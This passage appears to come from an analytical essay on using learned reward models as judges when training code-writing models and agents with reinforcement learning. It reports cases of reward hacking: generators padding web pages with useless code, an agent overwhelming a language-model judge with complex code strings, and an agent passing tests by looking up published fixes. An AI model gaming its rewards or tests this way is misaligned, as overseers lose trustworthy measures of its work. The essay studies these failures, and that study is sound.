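- A syntax check accepts a response only if it contains a single block of code that Python can parse.
- Any response that fails the check gets a reward of 0, and the judge's score r for a valid program becomes ln(1 + eʳ), which is always above 0.

The second guard is necessary because a scalar reward model's scores have no lower limit. If a valid but poor program scored −3 and invalid code got 0, the generator would learn to write invalid code. After the conversion, −3 becomes 0.05, while a score of 4 only rises to 4.02. The conversion also shrinks the differences among low-scoring programs, and 32% of the programs had negative scores at the start of training.

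The guards affected a large share of the early rewards. The proportion of invalid responses rose at first, then fell from 30–37% to about 7% for the smaller generator and 1.3% for the larger one by step 250.

A program that Python can't parse fails every test, so a judge that had learned correctness in general would give it a very low score. Zhu and colleagues warn that a reward model may instead give a high score to code that looks plausible but has broken syntax. CodeScaler's training data may partly explain this, because fragmented code appears mostly early in reinforcement learning and the team had discarded the programs from the first 100 steps. The judge learned from a limited range of programs, and a generator in training can start to produce programs outside that range. A syntax check easily catches code that can't be parsed, but nobody can write a similar check for a program that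 runs but miscounts.

The guards also complicate the comparison between judges, because the 29.3% for SkyworkRM comes from training without them. Adding the guards raised that figure to 32.0%, and then replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler added another 6.6 points. The execution labels therefore account for most of CodeScaler's lead. Zhu and colleagues did not report training with CodeScaler alone, so it is unknown how much its result depends on the guards.

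Zhu and colleagues also kept a penalty, omitted by some recent methods, that grows as the generator's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. They found that it helped stabilise training with a judge. It also limits how far the generator can exploit the judge.

### Two judges that looked alike

The two early judges that Shum and colleagues tested on coding agents show a similar mismatch. Using them to choose among attempts produced gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but training collapsed when the second supplied the reward. The first judge's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

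Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to those two differences. They argue that when a wrong attempt scores higher than a correct one, the update pushes the generator in the wrong direction, and that this happens more often when AUC is low. Poor calibration, they argue, makes rewards too large or too small. But their derivation uses a simple form of reinforcement learning that weights each attempt by its raw score, whereas the training method they describe uses the group formula. Under that formula, doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the update, and attempts are compared only with others at the same issue. Their AUC mostly compares attempts at different issues, so we can infer little from it about the comparisons used in training.

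The collapse also suggests that the second judge was worse at comparing attempts at the same issue, at least below the top rank. If the judges had differed only in recognising hard issues, they should have been about equally good as rewards, because difficulty cancels out within a group. Scores that Shum and colleagues show for eight randomly chosen issues, with 32 attempts at each, support this explanation. The first judge separated successes from failures, while the second often gave successes low scores and failures high ones.

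The two judges had equal amounts of training data. The first learned from several agents' attempts at tasks from several sources, with two successes for each failure. The second learned only from Claude Sonnet 4's attempts at tasks from one source, with four failures for each success. Any of these differences could have mattered. If the generator was a Qwen model, as in Shum and colleagues' main experiment, the second judge's training data also included no attempts by models from that family.

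### Tests and judge together

In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test result:

- 1 + s if the patch passed its tests,
- s if it failed them,
- s − 0.5 if the agent did not finish.

When the reward combines tests and the judge, a passing patch earns at least 1 and a failing patch at most 1, so the judge only affects the ranking of patches with the same test result. The generator, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training on this combined reward and 51.8% after training on tests alone. With the judge alone, it improved faster at first but ended up weaker, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the judge's scores.

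They also tested the trained generators on other benchmarks. One of these generators had been trained with a deliberately weak judge, which was itself trained on only 5,000 examples.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Judge alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
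| Weak judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with the combined reward gave the highest score on all four benchmarks, 1.5 to 2.5 points above training with tests alone. Three points on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 issues, so the consistency across benchmarks is more convincing than any single gap. Training with the judge alone is a stricter test of what SWE-RM learned, because its errors aren't corrected by test results. The resulting model scored within 1.3 points of the one trained with tests alone on every benchmark, including Terminal-Bench, which has a different kind of task.

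The gain from the combined reward may not require a judge trained on execution labels. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the generator compare its own attempts at a task when they had the same test result. They added a small reward for attempts with better debugging behaviour, while still rewarding passes more than failures. This improved results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Much of the benefit of a judge in this role could come from favouring careful work.

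Two other teams trained agents without any test rewards. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning judge that compares four patches at a time and classified about 72% of patches correctly. In just under 300 steps, an agent trained only on the judge's output improved from solving about 16% of SWE-bench Verified to 26.2%, with no collapse. This agent also had a safeguard, because its editing tool discards any change with a syntax error. Xu and colleagues did not train the same agent on test results, so it is unclear how much the judge's errors limited its improvement.

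*Dockerless* does include that comparison. Its researchers trained one 9-billion-parameter agent with three different rewards. Both judges had learned from execution labels.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE judge | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless judge | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

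Training against the DeepSWE judge either did not help the model or made it slightly worse. Yet *Dockerless* reports that this judge has an AUC of 0.667 on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.810 for the paper's own judge. So a judge can predict which patches pass much better than chance and still be useless as a reward. The judge that came close to matching the tests had the advantage of seeing the developer's fix.

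### Generators that exploited their judges

The clearest recent cases of exploitation involve judges that researchers prompted rather than trained on execution labels. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a model to build web pages. When judges scored the pages from source code and screenshots, the model learned to write more and more styling code and JavaScript, which raised its scores. Another judge operated each page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, and scored what happened. Extra code that did nothing would not affect that score. With this judge as the reward, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

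*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes an agent that learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These overwhelmed the language model judging the actions, so it accepted wrong answers. Adding a check on style stopped this.

A stronger judge may be harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions, using a panel of stronger judges to check the rewards. When GPT-4o-mini judged the medical answers, the panel rejected about 39% of the points that the generator had newly learned to earn, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The real quality of the generator's answers peaked at step 200. When the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the generator kept improving until training ended.

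Models can exploit tests too. When the Qwen Team trained an agent on test results alone, 28.6% of its attempts across three benchmarks passed after using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. Penalising these shortcuts reduced that share to 0.6% and raised the share of issues solved without them from 40.2% to 60.5%. "Real test rewards" are therefore an imperfect standard to compare a judge against.

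The generator trained against AceCodeRM got steadily worse, which is the closest thing to exploitation among the judges trained on execution labels. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether AceCodeRM's scores kept rising as the generator's performance fell. If they did, the generator was exploiting the judge.

### What the generator's progress says about the judge

The best evidence that CodeScaler learned something about correctness comes from a longer training run. Zhu and colleagues continued training the 8-billion-parameter generator to 650 steps and measured it every 50 steps. The judge's scores and the share of problems solved both rose throughout. If the judge had relied mainly on length or comments, its scores should by then have been rising without a matching rise in problems solved, as in the invented example.

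This run used the DeepCoder problems, though, where the judge's training data helped it most, and it kept the guards and the penalty in place. The stability checks cover invalid code, scores and solved problems, but not program length. If programs grew much longer while the solve rate rose, the generator would have been learning both to program and to write what the judge scores highly.

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead over the tests to its denser scores, which differ even when all eight programs pass or all eight fail. If density alone were enough, a judge could help without knowing much about correctness. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a dense reward without a judge by rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed instead of only for passing them all. In the main experiment, this sped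 up early learning but hardly changed the final result, with 40.9% of problems solved against 40.6%. With another model it did worse, 44.2% against 46.4%.

Li and colleagues found that a program's pass rate is a poor guide to how close it is to being correct. A crude brute-force program can pass most tests, while a nearly correct one can fail many over one small mistake. A dense reward therefore has to steer training toward correct programs to be useful, which suggests that CodeScaler's scores contain more than noise.

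However, a reward can improve a model's code without measuring whether the code is correct. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards for diffusion models that write code. For one of these models, replacing test results with a static check, which examines the code without running it and so doesn't measure whether it gives the right answer, raised accuracy on HumanEval from 53.9% to 67.1%. Gains on two other benchmarks were less than a percentage point. Diffusion models may be unusual in this respect, but the result shows that an improved generator is not enough evidence that the judge used to train it recognises correct programs.

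Three of the four benchmarks Zhu and colleagues used consist of contest problems, as does most of DeepCoder. If contest tests tend to miss a certain kind of bug, both the judge's labels and the final tests would miss it, so the generator could write more of these bugs without lowering its score at any stage. Finding them would take much more thorough tests, or people reading the programs.

Xu and colleagues warn that a fixed judge's scores can stop reflecting real quality as the generator improves, and they propose correcting the judge during training with fresh test results. The Qwen Team argues more broadly that no fixed reward can stay effective as generators get stronger. CodeScaler is a counterexample, but only over 650 training steps. Its generator also still solved well under half of the problems on most of the benchmarks. A judge that had learned correctness in general would not need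 fresh test results whenever the generator started writing code differently, so how often a judge needs them is a measure of what it has learned.
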